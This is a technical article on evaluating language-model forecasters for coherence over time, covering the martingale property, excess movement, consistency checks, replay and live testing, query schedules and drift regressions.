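# Testing language-model forecasters for coherence over time

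## What a coherent series of forecasts looks like

A language-model forecaster uses a large language model to answer questions about future events with probabilities. Testers usually grade one by waiting for the events and comparing its probabilities with what happened. To test coherence over time, they instead ask it the same question repeatedly as news arrives and study how its answers change, which they can do without knowing the outcome.

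Suppose a forecaster is asked on the first day of each month from July to December whether the central bank will cut its main interest rate before 31 December, and answers 0.30, 0.38, 0.45, 0.53, 0.61 and 0.70. Each of these answers could be reasonable, because inflation may have fallen unexpectedly every month and each rise may have been a fair response to the news. But if the forecasts climb in the same way on two hundred unrelated questions, anyone who had the July answers could have predicted most of the later increases, so the July answers were too low.

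A forecast series is a list of dated answers to one question, and each change from one query date to the next is a revision. Suppose the series had instead been 0.30, 0.75, 0.25, 0.80, 0.30, 0.70. Each of the five revisions crosses 0.5, and the last forecast is exactly as far from certainty as the first. Events in a turbulent year could produce such a series once, but a forecaster that produces one on question after question is reacting to something other than information.

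### From question to probability

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys how language-model forecasters work. The forecaster starts with a question, a rule for deciding the answer, a date by which the answer will be known, and whatever information was available before the forecast date. The model then works in a loop, choosing an action such as a web search or a calculation and taking in the result, until it issues a probability. Without the tools and the loop, the model answers from the prompt alone. "Forecaster" here means the model together with its prompt, search tools, any memory, and any averaging over several answers.

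For example, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, print the instructions for a forecaster built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Each query supplies a forecast date, a resolution date, the question and the resolution criteria. A standing instruction requires the model to answer as if the forecast date were the present and to use no later knowledge. The model can search the web, but one filter admits only pages published before the question's release date, and another excludes prediction markets. The model returns a number between 0 and 1, a short explanation, a few reasons on each side and a list of the main uncertainties.

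Forecasting systems typically handle each query separately, as Yuan and colleagues note. Such a query is called stateless because the prompt contains none of the model's earlier forecasts or reasoning. The July answer of 0.30 and the August answer of 0.38 come from separate runs on different sets of news, so the second is not a revision of the first in the ordinary sense. Nothing in the system forces the two numbers to fit together. If they do, it is because the model weighed the evidence in the same way both times.

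The knowledge cutoff is the date after which events are absent, or nearly absent, from a model's training data. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) gives an example: a model trained on data up to August 2024 has no information about who won that year's US presidential election unless an outside tool supplies it. The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy once the outcome is known. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so a forecast of 0.70 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster that answers 0.50 to everything gets 0.25.

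### The martingale property

A coherent forecast series has the martingale property: the expected next forecast, given everything known now, equals the present forecast. In symbols, with p(t) for the forecast on date t,

E[p(t+1) | information at t] = p(t).

Suppose today's forecast is 0.40, and after tomorrow's committee vote it will be either 0.70 or 0.20. Coherence requires today's forecast to equal the expected value of the next one. If q is the chance that the forecast rises, then 0.70q + 0.20(1 − q) = 0.40, which gives q = 0.4. If a rise and a fall were equally likely given today's evidence, the expected next forecast would be 0.45, so the forecaster should have answered 0.45 today.

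Both possible revisions in this example are large, and neither is a fault. The fault to look for is predictable drift, where the average revision over many cases is predictably above or below zero given earlier information. He and colleagues also say informally that nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision, which is too strong if taken literally. Suppose the forecast that a government will fall this month is 0.05, with a confidence vote on Friday. There is a 5% chance that the vote goes badly and the forecast rises to 0.81, and a 95% chance that it goes well and the forecast falls to 0.01. The next revision will be downward nineteen times out of twenty, but the forecast is coherent because the rare rise is large enough to make the average revision zero.

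The property holds because today's probability is already an average over the news that may come. If H is the event and E some piece of news, then P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E), and the right-hand side is the expected forecast after the news. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates the rule with a violation of it, from the witch trials that the confessor Friedrich Spee observed. The courts treated an accused woman's flight as proof of guilt, but they also treated her staying as proof, on the grounds that the devil had detained her. A court that will be more convinced tomorrow whatever she does should either be more convinced today or stop counting her behaviour as evidence.

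The martingale property holds only under two conditions, which *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (Foster and Stine, 2021) sets out. First, the event must stay fixed while the data change. "Will it rain tomorrow?", asked every morning, is a new question each day, so its answers need not form a martingale. Second, everything available on one query date must still be available on every later one (nested information). Under these conditions, the revisions average zero and are uncorrelated with one another. For example, after a rise in August, the September revision should still average zero, even if a small further rise is more likely than a large fall.

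The expectation in the formula uses the forecaster's own probabilities for future news, but a tester sees only the news that actually arrives. A forecaster whose expectations about the world are consistent but badly mistaken could therefore show drift. A test on real questions checks coherence jointly with a reasonable grasp of how events tend to unfold.

We can assess the second list of interest-rate forecasts, the jumpy one, with two more quantities, movement and uncertainty reduction. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) introduced them for judging people's beliefs in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. Movement is the sum of the squared revisions over a series, so it grows with every revision. Uncertainty is greatest when the forecast is 0.50 and zero when it is 0 or 1, and uncertainty reduction is the amount by which it falls between the first forecast and the last.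 Augenblick and Rabin prove that a coherent forecaster's movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average.

Their example is the chance of two heads from two tosses of a fair coin, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the chance falls to 0% and stays there, so there is little movement. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50%, and the second toss takes it to 0% or 100%. Averaged over the four equally likely sequences, movement is 3/16, equal to the uncertainty at the start. When a forecaster's movement regularly exceeds its uncertainty reduction, the surplus is called excess movement, and it means that the forecasts are changing more than what the forecaster has learned justifies.

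Other work applies the martingale property to language models on a much shorter timescale. He et al. compare a model's position at the beginning and end of a single stretch of reasoning, and *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) tracks a sequence of answers that the model generates. In both settings, no news arrives over a period of days, so the results do not carry over directly to a series of forecasts.

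### Testing without an answer key

Grading a forecast by its outcome means waiting until the question resolves, which could be next year or in 2040. Testers can instead use questions that have already resolved, but only if the answers are not in the model's training data, and testers often do not know clearly what the data contain. Expert judgement helps only while the experts are better than the forecaster. A test of coherence needs neither outcomes nor experts. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a woman whose probability of a Republican win in the next presidential election goes from 35% to 54%, then 78%, then 44%. An observer who does not know the right probability on any of those days can still judge whether changes of that kind look like learning.

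For language-model forecasters, the approach goes back to *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023). The paper starts with chess engines, which play so far above human level that no human can reliably tell when a single evaluation is wrong. But rotating the board doesn't change the value of a position without pawns or castling. The engine Leela Chess Zero sometimes gave very different winning chances to the original and rotated positions, so at least one evaluation had to be wrong, even if nobody could tell which.

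Fluri and colleagues then tested forecasting, where no one yet knows the right answers. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 380 questions, each in several logically related forms. The probabilities of an event and of its negation should sum to one, but GPT-4 missed by more than 0.2 on 10.9% of pairs and GPT-3.5-turbo on 52.6%. On Bayes' rule, which relates the probabilities of two events to their conditional probabilities, GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5-turbo, with strong violations in 58.8% of cases against 68.6%. They measured random variation between answers in the paraphrase check, where it explained less than a fifth of the strong violations. Another check had the models predict results for a series of years, such as the men's 100-metre record in 2025, 2028 and 2032, where the predicted times should never get slower. This doesn't test coherence over time, because all the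 answers come from the same day and are based on the same information.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) extended this to ten checks and measured violations of all of them in money. It treats the forecaster's probabilities as prices at which the forecaster must trade. If the probabilities contradict one another, a trader can combine bets to profit whatever happens, and the size of the violation is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

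Here is how it works for a forecaster that gives 0.60 to a Democratic win and 0.60 to a Republican win, where one of the two must happen. The market pays by a logarithmic rule: someone who moves a price from a to b earns log b − log a if the event occurs and log(1 − b) − log(1 − a) if it doesn't. The trader moves both prices to 0.50. On the party that wins, this loses 0.182 (the log of 0.5/0.6). On the party that loses, it gains 0.223 (the log of 0.5/0.4). The net gain is 0.041 either way, or about four cents in a market with a one-dollar subsidy. For any event x and its negation, the guaranteed profit is

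V = −2 log( √[F(x)(1 − F(not x))] + √[(1 − F(x))F(not x)] ),

where F is the forecaster's probability. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when V reaches 0.01, roughly the value for the pair 0.50 and 0.60. The measure is harsher near the extremes. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 also misses a total of one by 0.10, but V comes to about 0.057, since an event that the forecaster all but excludes is very cheap to bet on.

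They tested forecasters built from eight models on questions with known outcomes, some from two forecasting platforms and others generated from news articles, so that they could compare violations with Brier scores. The table shows five of the ten checks. Its third column gives the share of cases that o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed. The last column gives the correlation, across forecasters, between the average violation and the average Brier score; a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. Each pair of figures lists the result for platform questions first and news questions second.

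| Check | What must hold | o1-mini failures | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same event in other words, same probability | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is no more than P(A) or P(B), and no less than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
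| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 47%, 45% | 0.20, −0.11 |

Over all ten checks together, the arbitrage measure's correlation with Brier scores was 0.62 on the platform questions and 0.49 on the news questions. A second measure, which counts how many standard deviations a set of answers lies from consistency, correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66. These results are encouraging for evaluating forecasters before outcomes are known, and Paleka and colleagues also released a set of questions resolving by 2028 for that purpose. But the results rest on little more than a dozen forecasters, and they may partly reflect general ability, since better models tend to be better at everything. Error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models, correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the arbitrage figures.

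Making a forecaster more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a version of GPT-4o-mini that adjusted its forecasts to remove contradictions before answering. It improved on the checks used to correct it, but not reliably on other checks or in Brier score. They also point out that a forecaster that answers 0.50 to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. It would also pass a test for drift, because it never revises its forecasts.

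Newer models still give incoherent forecasts. In Yuan and colleagues' test, the sum of the GPT-5.1 forecaster's probabilities for an event and its complement differed from one by about 0.22 (root mean square). Shifting the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. A second model, trained to read the reasoning behind the related forecasts and reconcile them, improved it by 9.3%. Without access to that reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%, so most of the benefit came from the reasoning rather than from making the probabilities consistent.

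*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports better results, with excellent consistency scores for most models. However, its checks compare the possible outcomes of a single event, which is probably easier than keeping forecasts consistent across separately posed questions.

All of these checks compare answers given at one time, and Paleka and colleagues call theirs static. The expected-evidence check is closest to the martingale property; it uses the same equation, with a hypothetical B in place of tomorrow's news. Its link with accuracy was inconsistent, at 0.20 and −0.11 in the table and 0.77 and 0.06 on the second measure. This is weak evidence that drift will track accuracy, though a hypothetical is also a poor substitute for a real event. Only queries before and after an event can catch a forecaster that coherently states on Monday how far a minister's resignation would move its forecast, then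 moves it twice as far when the minister resigns on Friday.

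## Choosing the questions, the dates and the form of the query

A tester can put such before-and-after queries to a forecaster in a live test or a replay. In a live test, the questions are still open, and the forecaster answers on each query date using the information available by then. In a replay, the outcomes are already known, and the tester gives the forecaster dated news in its original order.

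### Live or replayed

In a live test, the model cannot already know what happens later, because it has not happened yet. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call live testing the gold standard for measuring accuracy, and it has the same advantage for measuring coherence. However, it is slow. Even a test that needs no outcomes has to wait for revised forecasts, so six monthly forecasts take five months to collect. A live test also cannot be repeated. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, point out that nobody can recreate a past forecasting condition for a model released later. If a tester notices in December that the prompt was badly worded, the July forecasts are useless.

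Replay avoids both problems. Ye and colleagues built their replay from 1,568 resolved events on the prediction market Polymarket and 18.8 million news articles. On each query date the search tool returns only articles dated on or before that day, which meets the nested-information condition, and the tester can rerun any date with another model or prompt. However, the articles the forecaster actually reads may not be nested. Two runs on the same date can follow different research paths, and a forecaster may miss in April an article it relied on in March.

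The main risk of replay is that the answer leaks through the training data or misdated search results. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) separates questions that resolve before the model's training cutoff, where the model may recall the outcome, from those that resolve after it, where the model has to reason. A leak inflates coherence scores as well as accuracy scores, because a model that has memorized the outcome can answer 0.97 on every date and show almost no drift and no excess movement.

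Keeping only the safe questions makes the series short. Ye and colleagues use evaluation questions that all open and close between March and May 2026, so that they fall after the knowledge cutoff of all twelve models tested (or after the release, where the cutoff is unknown). That leaves 230 events and 797 query dates, about three and a half per event. Replay is therefore good for comparing forecasters or prompts on short questions, but a question that runs for a year usually needs a live test. A tester who saves every page the forecaster retrieves during a live test can replay that test later.

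### Setting the query dates

The simplest schedule is a fixed interval, such as the first of every month. It includes quiet months, which matter because changing a forecast when nothing has happened is one of the faults the test is meant to find. But questions that stay open longer get more queries, so they dominate the results. To limit this, Ye and colleagues give a question with n candidate days about √n query dates, with a minimum of three and a maximum of ten. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses five dates with growing gaps, because questions are often most active soon after they open. For a question open for 70 days, the dates fall on roughly days 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69. A tester can work out either schedule on the day a question opens, as long as the formula uses the announced closing date.

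The alternative is to choose dates based on events. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, look for new evidence whenever someone comments on a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. Ye and colleagues divide the time each question is open into stretches and, within each, favour days with large market moves and heavy news coverage. Such dates yield more news per query, so they suit a test of whether a forecaster responds to evidence at all. But they are also the moments when other people changed their minds, and testing on them could miss a forecaster whose forecasts wander in weeks with little news.

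Choosing query dates by market moves can also make a coherent forecaster appear to drift. In the confidence vote example, a forecast of 0.05 moves to either 0.81 or 0.01. If the tester queries again only when the market has moved by at least 0.30, every repeat forecast on record will be 0.81, and the forecaster will seem to revise upwards by 0.76 every time. The tester can avoid this by also querying the questions whose markets have moved less, on a closing date fixed in advance. For each rise of 0.76 there will then be, on average, nineteen falls of 0.04, which cancel it.

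A trigger for querying the model is safe only if the tester could have applied it on the day, without knowing what came later, and every question gets a final query whether or not the trigger fires. "The day of the month's largest market move" fails the first condition, because nobody knows which move is the largest until the month is over.

### What the model sees of its earlier forecasts

A stateless query tests only the model's judgement. Adding the previous forecast to the prompt tests updating, that is, how far the model moves that forecast in response to the latest news. A third option is to query an agent with a memory, which tests the system as people would use it. In one of their settings, Ye and colleagues let the model keep a notebook that carries its assessment, the supporting evidence and any open questions from one date to the next.

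The same model can pass a coherence test with one form of query and fail it with another. Suppose that news in August justifies raising a forecast from 0.40 to 0.60 and that nothing happens afterwards. Asked afresh each month, a model might answer 0.55, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.61. These forecasts move too much but show no obvious drift. If the model is shown its previous forecast, it might go only halfway to 0.60 each time, answering 0.50, 0.55 and 0.575. That series looks much more sensible, but anyone who knows the model's habit can predict its next revision.

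Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found a reversal of this kind, though on factual questions. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city. In a second prompt, they gave it advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and either showed or hid Gemma's first answer. When the advice contradicted that answer, Gemma switched in 85.0% of cases with the answer hidden and in 39.2% with it shown. They also used Bayes' rule to calculate how confident Gemma should have remained in its first answer. After contrary advice, its confidence was on average 0.30 too low when the answer was hidden and 0.09 too high when it was shown.

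The control condition in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment is more worrying for a test of drift. With no advice, the model's confidence was almost exactly right when its earlier answer was masked, but 0.21 too high when the answer was visible. In a series of forecasts, that would be a predictable revision caused entirely by the prompt. They showed the model its earlier choice between two options, not a probability, so a forecaster shown "0.38" may behave differently.

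It makes sense to start with stateless queries and then repeat the same questions and dates in whatever form people will use. Apart from sampling noise, any difference between the two sets of answers comes from the memory or the displayed forecast. Accuracy is a poor guide to which form to use, because the notebook improved the Brier score for six of the twelve models that Ye and colleagues tested and worsened it for the other six. It did cut the cost of a forecast by a median of 24% among the five proprietary models.

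An agent that decides when to update its forecasts may rarely do so. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) had to add encouragement to the prompts for the DeepSeek and Qwen models because, in early runs, these models submitted forecasts on the first simulated day and then only advanced the clock. The forecasts of such an agent show no drift or movement, so the tester should require a considered answer on every query date.

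The tester must also decide how much research the forecaster does for each answer. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracks an agent's probabilities within a single research run. On 229 questions, one agent's mean Brier score improved from 0.200 to 0.160 between its first and last recorded beliefs, although no new events had taken place. In one case, later searches turned up a clause in the resolution rule and a high price on Polymarket, which the agent used in its forecast. An agent may therefore revise its forecast between August and September only because it searched longer in September. And if it copies the market price, the test measures the market's coherence. Ye and colleagues withhold market prices from the forecaster, as do Lee, Mostafa and Shastri in *TimeSeek* (2026).

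### Questions that drop out

*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* discusses a forecast that the blogger Scott Alexander found suspicious because it fell almost every day. A commenter proposes a market on whether a ten-sided die, rolled once a day for ten days, will ever show a zero. The chance starts at about 65%. If no zero appears, the correct forecast falls every day, reaching 41% after five days and 10% after nine.

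If a tester keeps only the questions that are still open, the correct forecasts for questions such as "Will X happen by 31 December?" will fall over time. Suppose that question opens on 1 January at 0.40, with a constant hazard, meaning that X is equally likely to happen in any given week if it hasn't happened already. The chance that X doesn't happen all year is 0.60, so the chance that it doesn't happen in the first half is √0.60, or about 0.775. If X hasn't happened by the middle of the year, the correct forecast is 1 − 0.775, or about 0.225.

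Of a thousand such questions, about 225 have resolved YES by midyear and 775 are still open. The forecast on the open questions has fallen from 0.40 to 0.225, a drift of about −0.175, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. If the tester counts the resolved questions as 1, the average is (225 × 1 + 775 × 0.225) / 1,000, which is still 0.40. Leaving out the resolved questions also distorts movement. On the open questions alone, movement is 0.030 and uncertainty reduction is 0.065, so the forecaster appears to update too little. With the resolved questions included, both are 0.105.

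Halawi and colleagues drop query dates that fall after a question has resolved, which leaves them with 86% of the dates. That is reasonable when scoring accuracy, because there is nothing left to forecast. In a drift test, the outcome has to replace the missing forecast. One of their questions, open from 17 to 30 April 2023, was whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before May. It lifted off on 20 April, so a query planned for 25 April should be recorded as a probability of 1.

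The same fault is harder to spot when the query dates are set as fractions of a question's lifetime, which is known only after the question resolves. Suppose the tester queries each question halfway between its opening and its resolution. If X happens at the end of March, the query falls in mid-February; if X never happens, it falls at midyear. Every query comes before the event, so the jump to 1 never appears. For the question that starts at 0.40, the average forecast at the halfway point is about 0.265, a false drift of −0.135. Halawi and colleagues warn against such schedules for a different reason. A "Will X happen by…" question that resolves early has resolved YES, so the query dates reveal the answer. Lee and colleagues place their five query dates at 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 99% of the time between a market's opening and its close. For a drift test, that works if the close is the announced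 date, but not if it is the day trading stopped because the event had happened.

Filters meant to remove dull questions can do similar damage. Ye and colleagues exclude events where the market was already nearly certain of the outcome that then occurred. Among a hundred questions whose correct forecast is 0.95, this rule would remove the ninety-five or so that resolve YES. On the remaining five, a coherent forecaster falls from 0.95 to 0. They also exclude events whose market history is nearly flat and has no direction, which can inflate movement. In the example of the two coin tosses, the eventful series are the ones that begin with heads. Their movement is 5/16 and their uncertainty reduction is 3/16, so keeping only those series produces excess movement of 1/8 from perfect forecasts. Both filters are sensible for a benchmark meant to give models something to update on, but a drift test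 should not use them.

In a replay, choosing questions because they have resolved can also reveal the answer to the forecaster. "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can only be in a set of questions resolved by 2024 if the answer was yes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had resolved early in this way. Their remedy is to use only questions where every possible answer could be checked by the time of the test.

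Questions written from news reports after the event have the opposite bias to the hazard example. One such question is whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so an honest forecast starts near 0 and ends at 1.

Even well-chosen questions may not be independent. If most of two hundred questions about US policy depend on the same election, the result will shift the forecasts for those questions on the same night, so the set provides closer to one observation of drift than two hundred.

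### When the question itself changes

Forecasting sites sometimes change the event a question describes while the question is still open. Suppose the question is whether a company will release a new model by 31 December, and in October the site adds that limited previews don't count. If a model forecasts 0.70 before the change and 0.45 after it, both forecasts may be right, because they refer to different events.

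Yuan, Ding and Vlachos discard questions that Metaculus marks as ambiguous and those whose criteria changed after submission. But a site may amend a rule because a borderline event has just occurred, so discarding amended questions may remove the ones with news. It is safer to save the original wording, use it in every query, and tell the forecaster to ignore any later version it finds online. The tester must then judge the outcome by the original wording too. Vague criteria are a separate problem, because a stateless model may interpret them differently in August and September. Questions with vague criteria are best removed before the first query, while nobody knows how they will turn out.

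Outcomes also need checking, since they now form part of the series. Paleka, Goel and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for questions that a search-based system resolved automatically. If the final forecasts are all 0.95 and that probability is correct, the average movement at resolution should be 0.0475. Recording 2% of the outcomes wrongly adds about 0.016, an increase of a third.

### Before the first query

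The following list covers what to fix and record in advance.

1. Write down the rule for choosing questions. Apply it using only what was known on the start date, and keep every question it selects.
2. Save each question's exact wording, resolution criteria and announced closing date.
3. List the query dates. If events will trigger some of them, write down the trigger and add a closing query for every question.
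4. When a question resolves early, enter 1 or 0 on all its remaining dates and keep it in the averages.
5. Fix the model version, prompt, tools, search budget and number of answers per date. Record the knowledge cutoff, and decide whether the forecaster may see market prices.
6. Specify what the model will see of its earlier forecasts, and which of its outputs counts as the forecast.
7. Decide what to do with unusable answers. Ye and colleagues replace them with equal probabilities for all outcomes, which in a yes-or-no series would add a false jump to 0.50 and back. A gap is better.
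8. Log every prompt, retrieved page and answer, with the time.
9. Choose the main measure, and say how much drift or excess movement will count as a failure.

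## Measuring drift and excess movement

If a forecaster has the martingale property, nothing known on one query date helps to predict its average revision by the next. Every test of drift uses this fact. The tester picks a number available on the query date, multiplies it by the next revision, and averages the products over many questions. With d(t+1) = p(t+1) − p(t) for the revision and f(t) for the chosen number, coherence requires

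E[f(t) × d(t+1)] = 0.

Augenblick and Rabin compare tests in this way. Economists call f an instrument. Below, p(0) to p(T) are the forecasts on one question, and if the question has resolved, p(T) is the outcome, 1 or 0. Setting f to 1 gives the mean revision. Of two common regressions, one uses the current forecast as f and the other uses the previous revision. Excess movement uses 1 − 2p(t).

### Three tests of drift

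The mean revision is the average of d over all the revisions in the test. A positive value means forecasts tend to rise towards YES, and a negative value means they tend to fall towards NO. For the interest-rate series that rose steadily from 0.30 to 0.70, the mean revision is 0.08 a month. The jumpy series has the same mean revision because it has the same first and last values as the steady one, and the movements in between cancel. Once outcomes are included, the total revision on a question is the outcome minus the first forecast, so the mean revision only compares the share of questions that resolved YES with the average first forecast.

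The mean revision also depends on how the questions are worded. Suppose a forecaster at first overestimates the probability of change, then lowers it by 0.02 a month. If half the questions ask whether a minister will resign and the other half ask whether a minister will stay in office, the probability of YES falls on the first half and rises on the second, and the revisions average to zero. To prevent this, the tester can decide in advance which answer to each question means change, and reverse the sign of the revisions where that answer is NO.

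The second test is a regression of the revision on the current forecast:

d(t+1) = a + b × p(t) + error.

The slope b is the covariance of revisions and current forecasts divided by the variance of the current forecasts. If b is positive, forecasts tend to become more extreme, with high ones rising and low ones falling. If it is negative, they tend to move back toward the middle. He et al. use this slope as their Martingale Score.

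The tester should check whether the intercept a and the slope b are both zero, because a forecaster that raises every forecast by 0.02 has a slope of zero but an intercept of 0.02. When the slope is negative, forecasts drift towards the level −a/b. With a = 0.02 and b = −0.10, that level is 0.20, so on average a forecast of 0.60 falls by 0.04 and a forecast of 0.10 rises by 0.01.

A straight-line fit can miss a curved pattern, such as forecasts that tend to rise when they start near either extreme and fall when they start in the middle. Foster and Stine note that no function of the earlier forecasts, straight or curved, should predict the revisions, so it is worth plotting the data and adding squared or higher terms.

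Giving each question its own intercept, to allow for differences between questions, biases the slope in this regression. The separate intercepts in effect subtract each question's average forecast, which includes later forecasts that nobody knew on the earlier dates. With two revisions per question, the expected slope for a perfectly coherent forecaster is about −1 instead of 0.

The third test replaces the current forecast with the previous revision:

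d(t+1) = a + c × d(t) + error.

A positive c means slow updating. The forecaster that moved only halfway to 0.60 each month has revisions of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.025, so c is 0.5. A negative c means the forecaster tends to reverse its last move, either because it overreacted or because its answers are noisy.

This test needs at least three forecasts per question, and its result depends on the interval between them. If a forecaster overreacts to news and corrects itself two months later, a regression of each monthly revision on the previous one may not detect the overreaction. The tester can add older revisions to the regression, but this makes the result harder to interpret.

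The requirements that revisions average zero and are uncorrelated have a long history in economics. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, describe how Nordhaus derived them for forecasts of a single number. Ordinary standard errors assume that errors have the same spread everywhere, but a probability forecast of 0.02 usually has much smaller revisions than one of 0.50. When Augenblick and Rabin simulated sets of 100 series from a perfectly coherent forecaster, a standard correlation test raised false alarms 67% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Heteroskedasticity-robust standard errors, which allow for unequal spread, brought the rate back to about 5%.

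### Excess movement

Excess movement compares how much the forecasts moved with how much uncertainty they removed:

X = Σ d(t+1)² − [p(0)(1 − p(0)) − p(T)(1 − p(T))].

For the forecast series 0.40, 0.50, 0.45, 0.60, 0.55, the squared revisions add up to 0.0375. Uncertainty rises from 0.24 to 0.2475, so uncertainty reduction is −0.0075. Subtracting this from the sum of squared revisions gives X = 0.0375 − (−0.0075) = 0.045.

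Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, the published version of their 2019 paper, turned the expected equality of movement and uncertainty reduction into a test of rationality. The proof is short. Consider one revision, from p to p + d. The new uncertainty is

(p + d)(1 − p − d) = p(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)d − d².

Uncertainty has therefore fallen by d² − (1 − 2p)d. Subtracting this from the movement, d², leaves (1 − 2p)d. Adding up all the revisions in the series gives

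X = Σ (1 − 2p(t)) × d(t+1).

On date t, the factor 1 − 2p(t) is known, and the expected revision is zero under the martingale property. Each term therefore has an expected value of zero, and so does their sum, which gives E[X] = 0. The proof requires no assumptions about what news arrives, how often it arrives or how informative it is.

The second formula gives the same answer for the worked series:

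| Step | Revision | Squared revision | 1 − 2p before the step | (1 − 2p) × revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.50 | +0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 0.50 to 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 | +0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| 0.60 to 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.0025 | −0.20 | 0.010 |
| Total | +0.15 | 0.0375 | | 0.045 |

Each term in the last column is positive when a forecast below 0.5 rises or a forecast above 0.5 falls, and it is larger the further the forecast was from 0.5. A positive average X therefore means that forecasts tend to return towards 0.5. Despite its name, excess movement is a drift test like the other three, with its own choice of f.

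It may seem odd that a forecaster that overreacts in both directions should drift towards 0.5. Augenblick and Rabin's model of updating shows why. It uses odds, the probability of YES divided by the probability of NO:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β.

The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence is if the answer is YES than if it is NO. A coherent forecaster has α = β = 1. Suppose its forecast is 0.20 and it is about to receive a clue that is right 80% of the time. It will move to 0.50 if the clue points to YES and to about 0.06 if the clue points to NO. The clue has a 32% chance of pointing to YES, so the new forecast will average 0.20, matching the current one as coherence requires. An overreacting forecaster with β = 2 moves to 0.80 or to about 0.015, for an average of about 0.27. The average rises because a forecast of 0.20 has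 more room to move up than down. A forecaster with β = 1/2 underreacts, and its average is about 0.18, which is further from 0.5 than the original forecast.

The other exponent, α, controls how much weight the forecaster gives to its previous forecast. If α is below 1, it underweights earlier evidence (base-rate neglect), its forecasts move back towards 0.5, and X tends to be positive. If α is above 1, it overweights its previous forecast (confirmation bias), and X tends to be negative. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations of 20 clues, each right 75% of the time, α = 0.95 produced 14% more movement than uncertainty reduction, and α = 0.75 produced 144% more.

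Such percentages come from averaging movement and uncertainty reduction over many questions, then dividing the first average by the second. The result should be 1. For the worked series alone, the ratio would be −5, which is meaningless. For comparison, Augenblick and Rabin analysed 3,408 people's forecasts of 291 geopolitical events and found a ratio of 1.20, or 20% too much movement.

X also depends less on the query schedule than the regression on the previous revision does, because its expected value stays at zero even if the tester skips a query date. For a question with several possible answers, the tester can compute X for each answer and add up the results. X doesn't work for a series of forecasts of a number, such as next year's inflation rate, because the tester can't tell whether a revision is large without knowing how uncertain the forecaster is. The tester can instead ask for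 the probability that inflation will exceed a fixed threshold.

Squaring the revisions gives little weight to changes among very small probabilities. A rise from 0.01 to 0.05 adds only 0.0016 to movement, although the forecast probability is five times as high. Augenblick and Rabin also give a logarithmic version, in which the factor 1 − 2p becomes log((1 − p)/p). In this version, a revision that starts at 0.01 counts about 5.4 times as much as an equal one that starts at 0.30, compared with 2.5 times in the squared version. The logarithmic version may therefore suit questions about rare disasters better.

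### What excess movement misses

The factor 1 − 2p is zero when the forecast is exactly 0.5, so any revision from there adds nothing to X. A forecaster that always moved from 0.50 to 0.75 would be badly incoherent, but X would be zero. The mean revision, 0.25, would reveal the problem. Language models that answer 0.50 when they have little information could therefore look more coherent on X than they are.

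Drift towards one answer can also cancel out in X. If every forecast rises by 0.02, a revision that starts at 0.30 adds 0.008 to X and one that starts at 0.70 subtracts 0.008. A forecaster that drifts back to some level other than 0.5 may have a positive or negative X. In the earlier example, forecasts drifted towards 0.20, so revisions from 0.40 would lower X and those from 0.60 would raise it. The regression on the current forecast detects the drift in both cases.

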